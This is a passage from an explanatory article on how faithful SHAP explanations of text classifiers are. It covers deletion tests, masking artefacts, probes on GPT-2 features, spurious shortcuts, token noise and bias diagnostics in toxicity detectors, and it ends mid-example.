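and then averaged over all texts. Here are the probabilities of "negative" for two orders of removal:

| Words removed | By support for "negative": not, very, good | By absolute value: not, good, very |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.711 | 0.711 |
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.354 |
| 3 | 0.426 | 0.426 |
| **AOPC** | **0.39** | **0.33** |

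Both columns use the same SHAP values. Ranking by absolute value gives a worse score because it removes "good" before "very", even though "good" counts against "negative" in this explanation.

### When removing the top words raises the probability

In longer texts, the ranking can reverse the result of a test. *Behind the [MASK]* (Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, 2026) studies three models that detect dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. All three use BERT, the larger network from which DistilBERT derives. One is an ordinary classifier, one is the same classifier with a prompt added around the transcript, and one fills in the blank at the end of "Patient has diagnosis". The test set has 48 transcripts, half of them from healthy speakers.

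They ranked the words by Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual text. They then masked the top words and recorded the change in the probability of dementia, averaged over five training runs:

| Model | Ranking | Top 5% masked | Top 20% masked | Top 50% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | support for dementia | −0.026 | −0.014 | −0.007 |
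| Classifier with prompt | support for dementia | −0.030 | −0.043 | −0.026 |
| Fill in the blank | support for dementia | −0.008 | −0.006 | +0.032 |
| Classifier | absolute value | +0.017 | +0.132 | +0.332 |
| Classifier with prompt | absolute value | +0.100 | +0.221 | +0.388 |
| Fill in the blank | absolute value | +0.051 | +0.094 | +0.180 |

Masking the half of the words ranked most important by absolute value raised the probability of dementia by up to 0.39. A word with a large absolute value can count against dementia, and removing such a word should raise the probability, so the rise does not by itself show that the explanations are unfaithful. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde also attribute the rise to such words, and warn against treating these rankings as reasons for a dementia prediction.

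The rows ranked by support for dementia are the relevant ones for judging whether the highlighted evidence mattered. Their results are discouraging because the largest fall, 0.043, is barely larger than its standard deviation across training runs, 0.041. A test can also keep the ranking by absolute value if it compares the change in output with the sum of the removed words' signed values, so that a rise counts as a success when the explanation predicts one.

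None of this directly tests SHAP. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde ran SHAP's Partition explainer on one version of the fill-in-the-blank model, but only as a side check and without deletion tests.

### The reaction to damaged text

The main objection to removal tests is that masked texts look like nothing the classifier met in training, so the test partly measures how it reacts to damage. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, give an example from a film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words". They removed its words one by one in the order given by Integrated Gradients, and recorded the probability of "positive":

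| Next word removed | Placeholder in its place | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| beautiful | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| images | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| solemn | 71.7% | 88.0% |
| the | 86.0% | 94.2% |
| and | 94.8% | 94.6% |

After three removals, comprehensiveness is 0.27 with placeholders and 0.11 with deletion, for the same explanation of the same prediction. The probability then rises again as more of the text is removed. When only "words" is left, the classifier gives it about a 95% probability of being positive. That word isn't positive, so the figure reflects how the classifier happens to handle fragments of text.

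*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) describes an extreme case in which someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word leaves a lone mask token, which never occurred in that training, so the output depends mostly on the network's initial weights and settings. SHAP would use this arbitrary output as its base value and measure every word's SHAP value from it.

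They argue that people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from its data, but the model's response to masked text also depends on arbitrary factors such as the random seed. This differs from the usual complaint that we can't tell whether lost information or unfamiliar text caused a drop in probability. For a given trained model, they say, the cause isn't in doubt, because replacing the words changed the output.

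These accidents make it risky to compare different models. Crothers and colleagues measured what share of the tokens they had to mask before a model's prediction changed. On a dataset of Wikipedia comments, BERT and its close relative RoBERTa detected toxic comments about equally well (macro F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7). But BERT's prediction stayed the same throughout the masking for 9% of comments, and RoBERTa's for 86%, so RoBERTa's explanations scored far worse. Yet about 91% of the comments were harmless, and there is no reason removing words from a harmless comment should make it toxic, so RoBERTa arguably behaved better.

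The warning is also relevant to a study by El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*. They trained a BERT model for legal text with and without a penalty meant to reduce stereotyping, and tested KernelSHAP explanations of its predictions about human-rights cases. With the penalty, classification performance hardly changed, but sufficiency got worse in all five training runs. They conclude that the explanations became less faithful.

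The penalty may instead have changed how the model reacts to mask tokens, which made up 90 to 99% of each text in this test. For the original model, average sufficiency barely changed, from 0.129 when the top 1% of tokens remained to 0.128 when the top 10% did. For the penalised model it rose from 0.160 to 0.180, which means that restoring more of the top tokens moved the output further from the original prediction. That is hard to explain if the test mainly measured the evidence in those tokens. Integrated Gradients gave the same direction of change, but its texts were masked in the same way, so this doesn't settle whether the mask tokens were responsible.

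### Replies to the objection

One reply is to remove words in a way that harms the model's accuracy less. Hase and colleagues removed random tokens in five ways and measured how much the models' accuracy fell. Replacing tokens with mask tokens lowered accuracy relatively little, as did blocking the network's attention to the removed tokens. Deleting tokens lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than the best method did, and replacing their internal representations with zeros lowered it by up to 10.5 points more than mask tokens did.

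Surprisingly, filling the gaps with likely words from a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. But the comparison was uneven because, according to the paper's supplement, the other methods took a majority vote over ten random maskings of each text, while this one used a single masking.

Another reply is to train the model on masked text. Hase and colleagues added a heavily masked copy of every text to the training data, with the same label. Accuracy rose by up to 22.9 points on masked texts and fell by only 0.7 points on average on ordinary texts. Comprehensiveness scores also fell, by as much as 24 points. On short film reviews, where they could try every possible set of words, the best achievable comprehensiveness fell from 56.3 to 49.3 points. So the highest score any explanation can get depends on whether the model was trained on masked text.

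*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) takes a similar approach and adds a statistical check that masked texts are no longer unusual inputs for the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the requirement part of its definition of faithfulness, under which an attribution is faithful only relative to a stated family of interventions, and masking qualifies only if the model was trained on masked contexts. Most SHAP explanations of ordinary text classifiers fail that standard, however accurately the software computes them. BERT's original training included mask tokens, but it hid only about 15% of the tokens in a text, whereas SHAP needs outputs for texts with nearly everything hidden.

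Retraining is a good solution for people who are still building a classifier, but it doesn't help explain one already in use, because the retrained network is a different model.

Crothers and colleagues offer a more modest defence of removal tests, accepting them for comparing several explanations of the same model because the network and the kind of damage to the input are then the same for each. For the comparison to be fair, the amount of damage must also be equal. Some tests remove information from each token in proportion to its attribution, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that these can penalise a method just because its scores cause more information to be removed.

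### When SHAP and the test share the same masking

Comparisons on a single model have another weakness if one of the competitors is SHAP. Suppose SHAP and the test both put placeholders in place of missing words and look at the same output. Comprehensiveness for the top word i is then

v(all words) − v(all words except i)

Comprehensiveness for a single word i is the change in the model's output when that word is added last, and the Shapley formula already includes this change with a weight of 1/n. Sufficiency for a single word uses v({i}), which the formula also includes. Both tests therefore reuse entries from the table of model outputs behind the SHAP values. They can show how well a few averages summarise that table, but they give no independent evidence about real edits.

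*Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models* (Firmawan and Darnoto, 2026) found that SHAP beat attention weights in a token-removal test for all four models studied, on both film reviews and hate speech. The test favours SHAP, which itself works by removing tokens, though attention weights may well be poor explanations. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (Manna and Sett, 2024) argues more generally that such tests mainly measure how closely an explanation method resembles the test.

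Their alternative compares texts without masking anything. They look for a small edit, such as a synonym or a misspelling, that changes the model's prediction, and check whether the explanation changes too. They call such a change in the explanation necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, which seems right, because an explanation could change a great deal and be wrong both times. A simpler precaution is to compute SHAP values with one kind of masking and test them with another kind of edit, ideally one that leaves a normal sentence.

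### An experiment inside a language model

Tests on the input can't show whether SHAP describes a model's internal computation. Xie and Al-Moubayed tried to find out by intervening on internal features of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They used SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative.

They took the model's internal state at the seventh layer for the last token of each sentence and passed it through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the state as 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at once. They then trained two probes to predict sentiment from these features. One was a logistic regression, which reached 76.1% accuracy. The other was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with one hidden layer, which reached 73.5% using 116 of the features.

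SHAP explained the probes' log-odds. To measure what the features did in GPT-2 itself, Xie and Al-Moubayed switched a feature off (ablation) or increased its activation (steering), and recorded how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. If the SHAP values also describe GPT-2, features with large values should have large effects of the same sign.

The main results come from steering all 116 features at the last token. The figures are rank correlations with the measured effects, and an asterisk marks those still significant after correction for multiple tests.

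| Probe | Method | Importance (size of effect) | Direction (sign included) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Raw weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| MLP | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| MLP | Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| MLP | Gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

Correlations of 0.256 and 0.279 are weak. The SHAP ranking accounts for only 7 or 8% of the variation in the ranking by effect. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the experiment on ten random draws of 20 features and corrected across all the draws, none of the correlations remained statistically significant. I would give this little weight, because 20 features are too few to detect a weak correlation reliably, and the linear probe's average over the ten draws was 0.264, almost the same as before.

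The lack of any correlation for direction looks worse, but it has a simple cause. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed SHAP values over 2,000 sentences. For the linear probe, this average is

wᵢ × (average activation in the 2,000 sentences − average activation in the reference sentences)

Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same data. The bracketed term would be zero without sampling error, so its sign and the sign of the average SHAP value are more or less random. The raw weights do better because increasing a feature by one unit changes the probe's log-odds by exactly wᵢ. The test therefore provides little evidence about the direction of SHAP values in individual sentences.

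Xie and Al-Moubayed examined individual sentences in a separate ablation test. Among the features active in a sentence, that sentence's own SHAP values had an average correlation with direction of 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the MLP. These values predicted direction better than the averages over the whole dataset did, as we would expect from the formula, but still poorly.

A further experiment changed the sentiment of sentences, either by deleting a sentence's only sentiment word or by adding a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. It then tested whether the attributions picked out the features whose activation had changed. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed feature gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one, with 0.5 meaning chance. SHAP scored 0.792 for inserted sentiment and 0.520 for deleted sentiment.

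Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deletion spreads small changes over many features, and that attributions detect the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence. But comparing insertions with deletions isn't quite fair here, because the inserted clause always came at the end of the sentence, where they read the activations, whereas a deleted word could be anywhere. SHAP values averaged over the dataset, which contain no information about the particular sentence, also scored 0.792 for insertions, so the high score may partly reflect features that respond to many kinds of sentence.

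### Exact values for the wrong model

The SHAP values for the linear probe were exact, so estimation error can't explain their poor match with GPT-2's behaviour. A correct explanation of the probe can still misdescribe GPT-2, because the two are different models.

Suppose features A and B always occur together, like "Hong" and "Kong" in the earlier example, and the probe puts all its weight on B while GPT-2's later layers use only A. SHAP would correctly attribute the probe's output entirely to B, but switching B off would not change GPT-2's output. Xie and Al-Moubayed's training method makes the probe likely to put weight on only one of two such features, because it sets most weights to zero, leaving only about 1,400 of the 32,768.

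The probe predicts whether a review is positive, while the intervention measures whether GPT-2 would continue with "wonderful" or "awful", so a feature could be good evidence for the label without affecting GPT-2's choice of word. A closer test of SHAP would treat the internal features as the players and GPT-2's preference between the two words as the payoff.

### Why agreement between methods is weak evidence

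Agreement between explanation methods can be weak evidence that they are faithful. El Kacemi and colleagues took agreement between SHAP and Integrated Gradients as a sign that their result was sound, a natural check when nobody knows the right answer. But in the GPT-2 experiment, the methods agreed with each other much more than with the measured effects. For the MLP probe, the rank correlations between SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, much higher than their correlations with the measured effects. For the linear probe, the three methods agreed perfectly because they all reduce to wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), but their correlation with the measured effects was only 0.256.

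The methods all explained the same probe and measured each feature relative to the same average activations. If the probe ignored a feature that GPT-2 used, all of them would miss it. Agreement between methods is better evidence when they have different weaknesses, but even then it can't replace intervening on the model we want to understand.

Disagreement between methods at least shows that the choice of method matters. In the dementia study, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde compared whether each of 20 words counted, on average, towards or against dementia under Integrated Gradients and Partition SHAP. The two methods agreed on only 11 words, barely more than the 10 expected by chance. "Cookies", which appeared in the picture the speakers were describing, counted towards dementia under Integrated Gradients and against it under SHAP.

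## Shortcuts the model uses and credit the method invents

When SHAP credits a word that looks out of place, such as "cookies" in the explanation of a dementia diagnosis, people often call it a spurious token effect. The phrase can mean two different things. The model may use the word because it happened to predict the label in the training data. This is a shortcut, which SHAP correctly reports, and it is a reason to fix the classifier or its data. Alternatively, the word may make no difference to the model in ordinary text but get credit because of how the software computed the explanation. This is an attribution artefact, and it is a reason to distrust the explanation.

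### Four combinations

A model relies on a token if its output changes when someone adds, deletes or replaces the token in texts that people might write. Whether SHAP gives the token a large value is a separate question, so there are four possible combinations.

| Does the model rely on the token? | SHAP value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | large | "9/10" in the review "Sat through it twice. 9/10." |
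| Yes | near zero | "lol" in the comment "idiot lol" |
| No | large | the full stop in the review "Terrible." |
| No | near zero | "Tuesday" in the review "Saw it on Tuesday and loved it." |

The first row resembles a real case. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that BERT classifiers trained on film reviews learn to largely ignore a review's text if it contains a rating such as "7 / 10". The two middle rows are less obvious, so here are some invented example outputs for them.

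| Tokens present | "idiot lol": log-odds of "toxic" | "Terrible.": log-odds of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| only "idiot" / only "Terrible" | 3 | −3 |
| only "lol" / only the full stop | 2 | 2 |
| both | 1 | −3 |

"Lol" raises the log-odds of "toxic" by 2 on its own and lowers them by 2 next to "idiot", perhaps because it turns the insult into a joke. These effects average to a SHAP value of 0, even though deleting "lol" from the actual comment would raise the log-odds from 1 to 3. The full stop makes no difference after "Terrible", and suppose the same is true in every other normal sentence. Its SHAP value is still (2 + 0)/2 = 1, because it raises the log-odds by 2 when its only neighbour is a placeholder.

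Because of the null-player property, an artefact in an exact explanation must come from masked texts in which the model does respond to the token. Approximate explanations can also contain artefacts from sampling error and from passages that the software does not divide, where the display colours every word, even those the model ignores.

### Token noise

Strange-looking tokens can have real effects. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, a working paper since revised with newer models, Mohammadi (2024) asked language models to choose between two flights and answer with a single letter. Flight A cost $200 and took five hours, and flight B cost $350 and took two. Mohammadi read the probability of the answer "A" directly from each model, so sampling noise can't explain the results.

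Four invisible zero-width spaces raised the probability of "A" from 0.438 to 0.531 in Meta's Muse Glimmer, which reversed its choice. A fifth lowered it to exactly 0.500. In Google's Gemma 4 12B, five blank lines lowered the probability from 0.915 to 0.593.

Mohammadi calls this sensitivity "token noise". The prompts were complete questions with nothing masked, so the models do rely on these characters. If SHAP gave an invisible character a large value, the explanation could well be correct, even though it looks absurd.

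A sensible-looking word in an explanation doesn't show that the model reasons sensibly. Suppose a toxicity classifier's explanation highlights an insult in an abusive comment. The classifier may take the whole sentence into account, or it may flag every text that contains the insult, including a complaint from the person insulted. Both kinds of classifier could produce the same explanation of the abusive comment.

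Mohammadi also computed Shapley values for the flight questions in two ways. The first divided credit among ten harmless edits, such as changing "Flight" to "Option" or a comma to a semicolon, and a 150-dollar change in the price of flight A. Every combination of these edits is a question that somebody could have written, so masking can't distort the values. For two of the four models, the ten edits together got more credit in magnitude than the price change on half of the 16 questions. For the other two, both Gemma models, the price change got more credit on three quarters of the questions. This is good evidence that wording sways the models' choices.

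In the second, the players were the 49 words and other pieces of the prompt, and underscores replaced absent words. For Muse Glimmer's answer, the two prices and two travel times together received only 11.2% of the prompt's total attribution magnitude. The "B." at the end of the instruction "Answer with a single letter, A or B." had the largest value. Mohammadi concludes that the answer instruction influenced this model more than the flights did.

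That conclusion is less secure, as some of Mohammadi's other figures show. They are changes in the log-odds of "A":

| Piece of the prompt | SHAP value | Effect when added first | Effect when added last |
|---|---|---|---|
| "B." in the instruction | −1.30 | −4.94 | −2.00 |
| B's travel time | −0.37 | 0.06 | −2.31 |
| A's price | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.88 |
| B's price | −0.03 | −0.25 | 1.50 |

The SHAP value of "B." is three and a half times as large as that of B's travel time, but masking the travel time has a slightly larger effect when the rest of the prompt is intact. Much of the SHAP value of "B." comes from prompts that consist mostly of underscores, so the difference looks like an artefact, although the model does rely on "B.". B's price is a real case of the "lol" problem, because its SHAP value is near zero but it has a large effect on the model's output for the actual question.

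The 11.2% is also hard to interpret because four of the 49 pieces would get 8.2% if every piece got the same credit. The models can evidently read the prices, because all four gave a flight a probability above 0.9 whenever it was better on one attribute and no worse on the other.

### Where artefacts come from

Every way of masking has side effects that can give credit to an irrelevant token. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) deletes absent words by default, because this keeps the text natural and because models trained to predict the next token were not trained on mask tokens. But deletion pushes the remaining words together, and placeholders that keep them apart can merge with their neighbours. Mohammadi removed absent commas instead of replacing them with underscores, because an underscore after a price would have merged with it.

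For one model, Qwen 3.8 27B, Mohammadi repeated the word-by-word calculation with other placeholders and other output scales. The median share of the prices and travel times stayed between 16.4% and 24.6%, compared with 19.1% originally. This suggests that the total doesn't depend heavily on those choices, but the values of single words could still have changed a good deal.

The way a tokenizer splits a word can also affect the word's SHAP value. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) computes SHAP values for subword tokens and adds them up for each word. This makes the display readable but doesn't necessarily remove the effect.

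Delaunay mentions the blood pressure reading "68/40", which tokenizers often split. Suppose a triage model raises the log-odds of "urgent" by 6 if a note contains both "BP" and the full reading, and by 0 if any part is missing. If the players are whole words, "BP" and "68/40" get 3 each. If the tokenizer splits the reading into "68", "/" and "40", there are four players and each gets 1.5. The reading's total rises from 3 to 4.5, the credit for "BP" falls from 3 to 1.5, and the slash looks as important as either number.

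Grouping words into phrases also changes how SHAP assigns credit. When Mohammadi combined each price or travel time with the words around it, making ten groups in all, the median share rose from 19.1% to 40.8%. It was 64.7% when the four attributes were separate players and all other words were pooled into a fifth. The model and prompts were the same throughout. A price grouped with its neighbours is also credited with their contributions, and positive and negative contributions cancel out within a large group. Values from the SHAP library's Partition explainer likewise depend on which words its tree groups together.

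Punctuation is the hardest case, because removing it can change how the rest of the sentence reads. "No, great fun" is praise, while "No great fun" is a complaint. The model would be right to use the comma here, and a large SHAP value for it would be correct. But replacing the comma with a mask token creates a third text, and the comma's value then depends partly on how the network handles that token. The highlighted punctuation that Bašić and colleagues saw in DistilBERT's explanations could come from the model's use of punctuation or from its handling of the mask token.

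### Tests with planted shortcuts

Researchers can test an explanation method by planting a shortcut, so they know what the method should find. Bastings and colleagues did this with BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network, using two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They invented tokens that don't occur in the data, inserted them into copies of real texts, and labelled each copy according to its inserted tokens.

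In the simplest version, one token meant class 0 and another meant class 1. In the second version, these tokens determined the label only if a third token was present. In the third version, the order of two tokens determined the label. The altered texts made each training set 20% larger.

Before looking at any explanations, Bastings and colleagues checked that the models used the shortcuts. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, these models were all at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained only on the original data scored 50%. They then measured precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut. They counted only the top token for the one-token shortcut and the top two for the others.

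Small technical choices had large effects. For BERT, ranking tokens by the length of their gradient vector gave a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, while ranking them by the average of the same vector's components gave between 0.34 and 0.46.

The study didn't test any Shapley methods. The most similar method it tested was LIME, which, like KernelSHAP, fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs for masked texts. On the shorter film reviews, with the shortcut that needs a further token, LIME's precision for BERT was 0.88 when absent words were replaced with an "unknown word" token and 0.62 when they were replaced with the mask token. The network and the shortcut were the same in both cases, so the masking must have led LIME to give some of the credit to the wrong tokens. KernelSHAP may well have the same weakness, but this experiment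 can't confirm it.

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) applied SHAP to shortcuts planted in Yelp reviews with ratings from 0 to 4. In 100 test reviews, a planted word associated with the top rating had an average SHAP value of 1.579 for that rating in BERT. When the researchers weakened the link between word and rating from 1 to 0.8 on their scale, the average fell to 0.533. SHAP therefore detected this simple kind of shortcut and roughly reflected its strength, which supports the first meaning of a spurious token effect.

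Delaunay's more recent tests use planted logical rules and include KernelSHAP. Some rules have two triggers, and either is enough. The simpler leave-one-out method, which removes one word at a time from the full text, fails on these rules because removing one trigger changes nothing while the other remains. SHAP would divide the credit between them. When probabilities were close to 0 or 1, KernelSHAP recovered such rules more reliably if it explained log-odds instead of probabilities, but it did worse on rules that need both triggers. On natural text, log-odds had no consistent advantage.

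In all these tests, the researchers knew what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't know, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers, for example to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to the images of one class. They counted a model as relying on this signal if adding it to images from other classes made the model assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if the model assigned fewer than 10% to it.

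When an image contained the tag, the four attribution methods tested usually highlighted it for models that relied on it. They were much less useful on images without the tag, and they performed poorly on the blur throughout. They also partly highlighted the tag for models that did not rely on it, which is an artefact of the attribution methods.

In an accompanying study, 200 people rated on a five-point scale whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. For classifiers that relied on a planted signal, the median rating from people who saw attribution maps was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about such signals. The only group that clearly rejected these classifiers had received the warning and seen explanations based on concepts such as "stripes" instead of attribution maps.

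Adebayo and colleagues tested only images and did not include SHAP, and they say it is unclear whether their findings carry over to text. Part of the problem surely does, because token masking gives values only to words in the text. Nobody can discover a shortcut by reading explanations of texts that don't contain it.

### Explanatory inversion

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested directly for artefacts in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* They worry that methods such as SHAP and LIME start from the model's output and look for features that go with it, which they call explanatory inversion. In their text experiment, they trained TinyBERT, a very small relative of BERT, to assign a sentence to class 1 if it contained "apple" or "banana". They then inserted an irrelevant word such as "peach" into 95% of the class 1 test sentences, so that the word predicted the label at test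 time but had played no part in training.

Their inversion score combines two measures, R for an explanation's reliance on the output and F for its faithfulness:

inversion score = √[ (R² + (1 − F)²) / 2 ]

| Method | R before | R after | Inversion score before | Inversion score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 7.4% | 46.0% | 60.9% | 70.8% |
| LIME | 3.2% | 5.4% | 58.0% | 58.5% |
| Integrated Gradients | 8.9% | 20.1% | 62.3% | 68.0% |

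The experiment does not show that SHAP invented credit for "peach", although SHAP looks worst in it. Token masking explains one sentence at a time, so a correlation between "peach" and the label across the test set can't affect the result. Any credit for "peach" must come from how TinyBERT responds to versions of the sentence with and without it, or from estimation error. TinyBERT may have learned a rule closer to "fruit" than to "apple or banana", in which case a large value for "peach" would be correct. Running the model on sentences that contain "peach" but neither "apple" nor "banana" would show whether it did.

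The scores also have problems. R measures how closely changes in a word's attribution follow changes in the model's output, but SHAP values must add up to the output, so they should follow it. (At one point the paper says that a higher R means less inversion, which contradicts its formula.) F is the average change in the output from removing each word, weighted by the word's attribution. In a sentence with no keyword, removing a word should change nothing, so even a perfect explanation would get an F of about 0. The same is true of a sentence with both keywords.

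Tan and colleagues give no figure for how closely the attributions for text matched the words that determine the label. For tables of numbers, they found that SHAP's similarity to the true feature importance fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points after they made an irrelevant feature correlate with the answer. This drop is better evidence of misplaced credit, though the models may also have responded slightly to the irrelevant feature.

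### Trigger words in toxicity detection

Researchers often look for shortcuts in toxicity classifiers because these models often flag harmless comments. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained RoBERTa on 20,000 reader comments from news sites and tested it on 4,000 more. It flagged 314 comments as toxic, but 118 of them were labeled harmless. They examined SHAP explanations of selected confident predictions and report that false positives often come from one trigger word, such as a swear word or a political term.

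This is plausible, but they don't count how many of the 118 fit the description. In their summary table, they give a single dominant word as the typical pattern for false positives, but in the text they say that SHAP highlights such words "occasionally". They also say that SHAP misclassified a comment, although the classifier made that mistake and SHAP only explained it. They don't report replacing a trigger word and running the classifier again, so the explanations could show a real shortcut or an artefact.

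*Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes a similar inference about a phishing email detector based on Google's Gemma, concluding from SHAP plots that it uses a simple and brittle rule. SHAP plots can suggest such a rule, but confirming it requires testing the detector on edited emails.

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) swapped words for race, gender or religion in comments, for example "black" for "white", and measured how much the predicted probability changed. They then checked whether this change correlated with the attribution given to the original identity word. They tried 16 variants of explanation methods, including KernelSHAP, on BERT, RoBERTa and three larger language models.

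Several methods did well at finding predictions that depended on identity words, so attributions can help reveal this kind of shortcut. KernelSHAP is not among the five variants singled out as best. With BERT, the best method was occlusion, which removes only one word from the full text. This makes sense, because swapping a word also leaves the rest of the comment intact, whereas a SHAP value averages over many fragments. However, attributions were unreliable for picking the fairest of several models.

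### Diagnosing one suspicious word

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained a neural network to detect toxic Wikipedia comments. The network gave "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic, and Integrated Gradients attributed most of this to "gay". If SHAP had given the same word a large value, four tests would help to find out why.

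| Test | Points to a shortcut | Points to an artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the word in fluent text | The output changes a lot | The output hardly changes |
| Change the masking | The SHAP value stays large | The SHAP value collapses or changes sign |
| Insert the word into texts of the other class | Many outputs move towards the suspect class | The outputs stay where they were |
| Retrain on data where the word does not predict the label | The word's effect and its SHAP value both shrink | The SHAP value stays large although replacing the word has no effect |

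Liu and Avci's network fails the first test badly. Replacing "gay" with "straight" lowered the probability of "toxic" to 8.5%, a drop of 4.75 in log-odds. Both sentences are harmless, so the network relies on at least one of the two words for no good reason. Trying "tall" or "Canadian" as well would show whether "gay" raises the score or "straight" lowers it.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this test. One language model rewrites texts to remove a suspected pattern, another checks that the correct label is still the same, and the average change in the classifier's output shows whether the classifier relied on the pattern. The paper tests classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Of ten patterns that correlated with the labels, the test confirmed that BERT relied on nine but RoBERTa on only six. In the data, the odds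 of one label were ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", yet neither model relied on this pattern. A word's correlation with the label therefore can't confirm that a model relies on the word, even when a SHAP plot suggests it does.

The model may still use a shortcut even if the output doesn't change. A second cue may be enough for the prediction, as in Delaunay's rules with two triggers, and then both cues have to be removed at once. The replacement may also carry the same information as the original. As they had expected, Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed none of the 13 sentiment features they tested on film reviews. But their edits had to preserve each review's sentiment, so they presumably replaced one positive expression with another, and the model could have used both.

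The second test is to recompute the SHAP values with mask tokens, with deletion and with ordinary filler words. If "gay" got a large value only with mask tokens, the size of that value would be an artefact, even though the first test has shown that the model does rely on the word. Mohammadi's comparison of a word's effect when added first and last also helps here, because a value that comes mainly from nearly empty texts reveals little about the actual sentence. A value that stays large with all three methods is more credible, but it could still depend on how the software splits or groups the words.

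To see how general the effect is, someone could add "gay" to other harmless comments in ways that leave them harmless, as in "my gay brother", and count how many the network now flags. Adebayo and colleagues' thresholds of 85% and 10% can serve as a rough scale. If the network flags few of them, it may rely on the word only in certain contexts, such as very short sentences.

Before editing any text, Ravuru and Srivastava look at existing texts that contain the pattern but don't have the label that usually goes with it. If the model wrongly predicts that label more often for these texts than for texts without the pattern, they go on to the replacement test.

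Retraining can show where the effect came from. Liu and Avci retrained their network on the same comments with a penalty for attributing toxicity to identity words. The toxicity probabilities for "I am gay" and "I am straight" became 14.1% and 14.4%, and accuracy on the original task rose from 95.5% to 95.8%. The attributions also fell to about zero, but that is weak evidence because the penalty forced them down. The nearly equal probabilities are much better evidence that the model had stopped using the shortcut.

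Changing the training data is a cleaner test than penalising attributions. If the word no longer predicts the label and the retrained model no longer reacts to it, the old correlation was probably the cause. But the reaction may persist. When Wang and colleagues balanced BERT's training data across racial groups and classes, the average effect of swapping racial identity words rose from 3.17 to 4.43 on their measure. Adding copies of comments with the identity words swapped reduced it to 0.50. An effect that persists after balancing may therefore still be a shortcut, perhaps one that BERT learned in pretraining on general text.

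## What a single number per word cannot show

Even an exact SHAP value, free of artefacts, leaves out most of what a classifier does with a word. An example with two words is enough to prove this. One moderation filter flags a message if it contains either word, and another only if it contains both. Each filter outputs 1 when it flags a message.

| Words present | Either word suffices | It takes both words |
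|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| only the first | 1 | 0 |
| only the second | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

In the first filter, which flags a message containing either word, the word added first contributes 1 and the other contributes nothing. In the second filter, which flags a message only if it contains both words, the word added first contributes nothing and the other contributes 1. Each word is added first in half of the orders, so both words get a SHAP value of 0.5 in both filters. But deleting one word from the message changes nothing in the first filter and removes the flag in the second, and the SHAP values don't show which will happen.

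A more sophisticated rule for dividing the credit wouldn't help. In each filter, the two words play the same role and the output is 1, so any rule that gives equal credit to words with the same role, and whose credits add up to the output, must give each word 0.5.

In a two-word text, let a and b be what each word adds to the base value on its own, and T what they add together. Their SHAP values are (T + a − b)/2 and (T − a + b)/2. We can recover T and the difference between a and b from these values, but not a and b themselves, because increasing both by the same amount without changing T leaves the SHAP values the same. Much more information is lost in longer texts. A ten-word text has 1,023 non-empty groups of words, each with its own model output, and SHAP summarises these outputs in ten numbers.

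### "Not good"

Negation causes the same problem. Take "not" and "good" from the earlier review, leave out "very", and compare that classifier with one that just adds up a weight for each word. These are their log-odds of "positive":

| Words present | Classifier with negation | Additive classifier |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| not | −0.6 | −2.1 |
| good | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| not, good | −1.5 | −1.5 |

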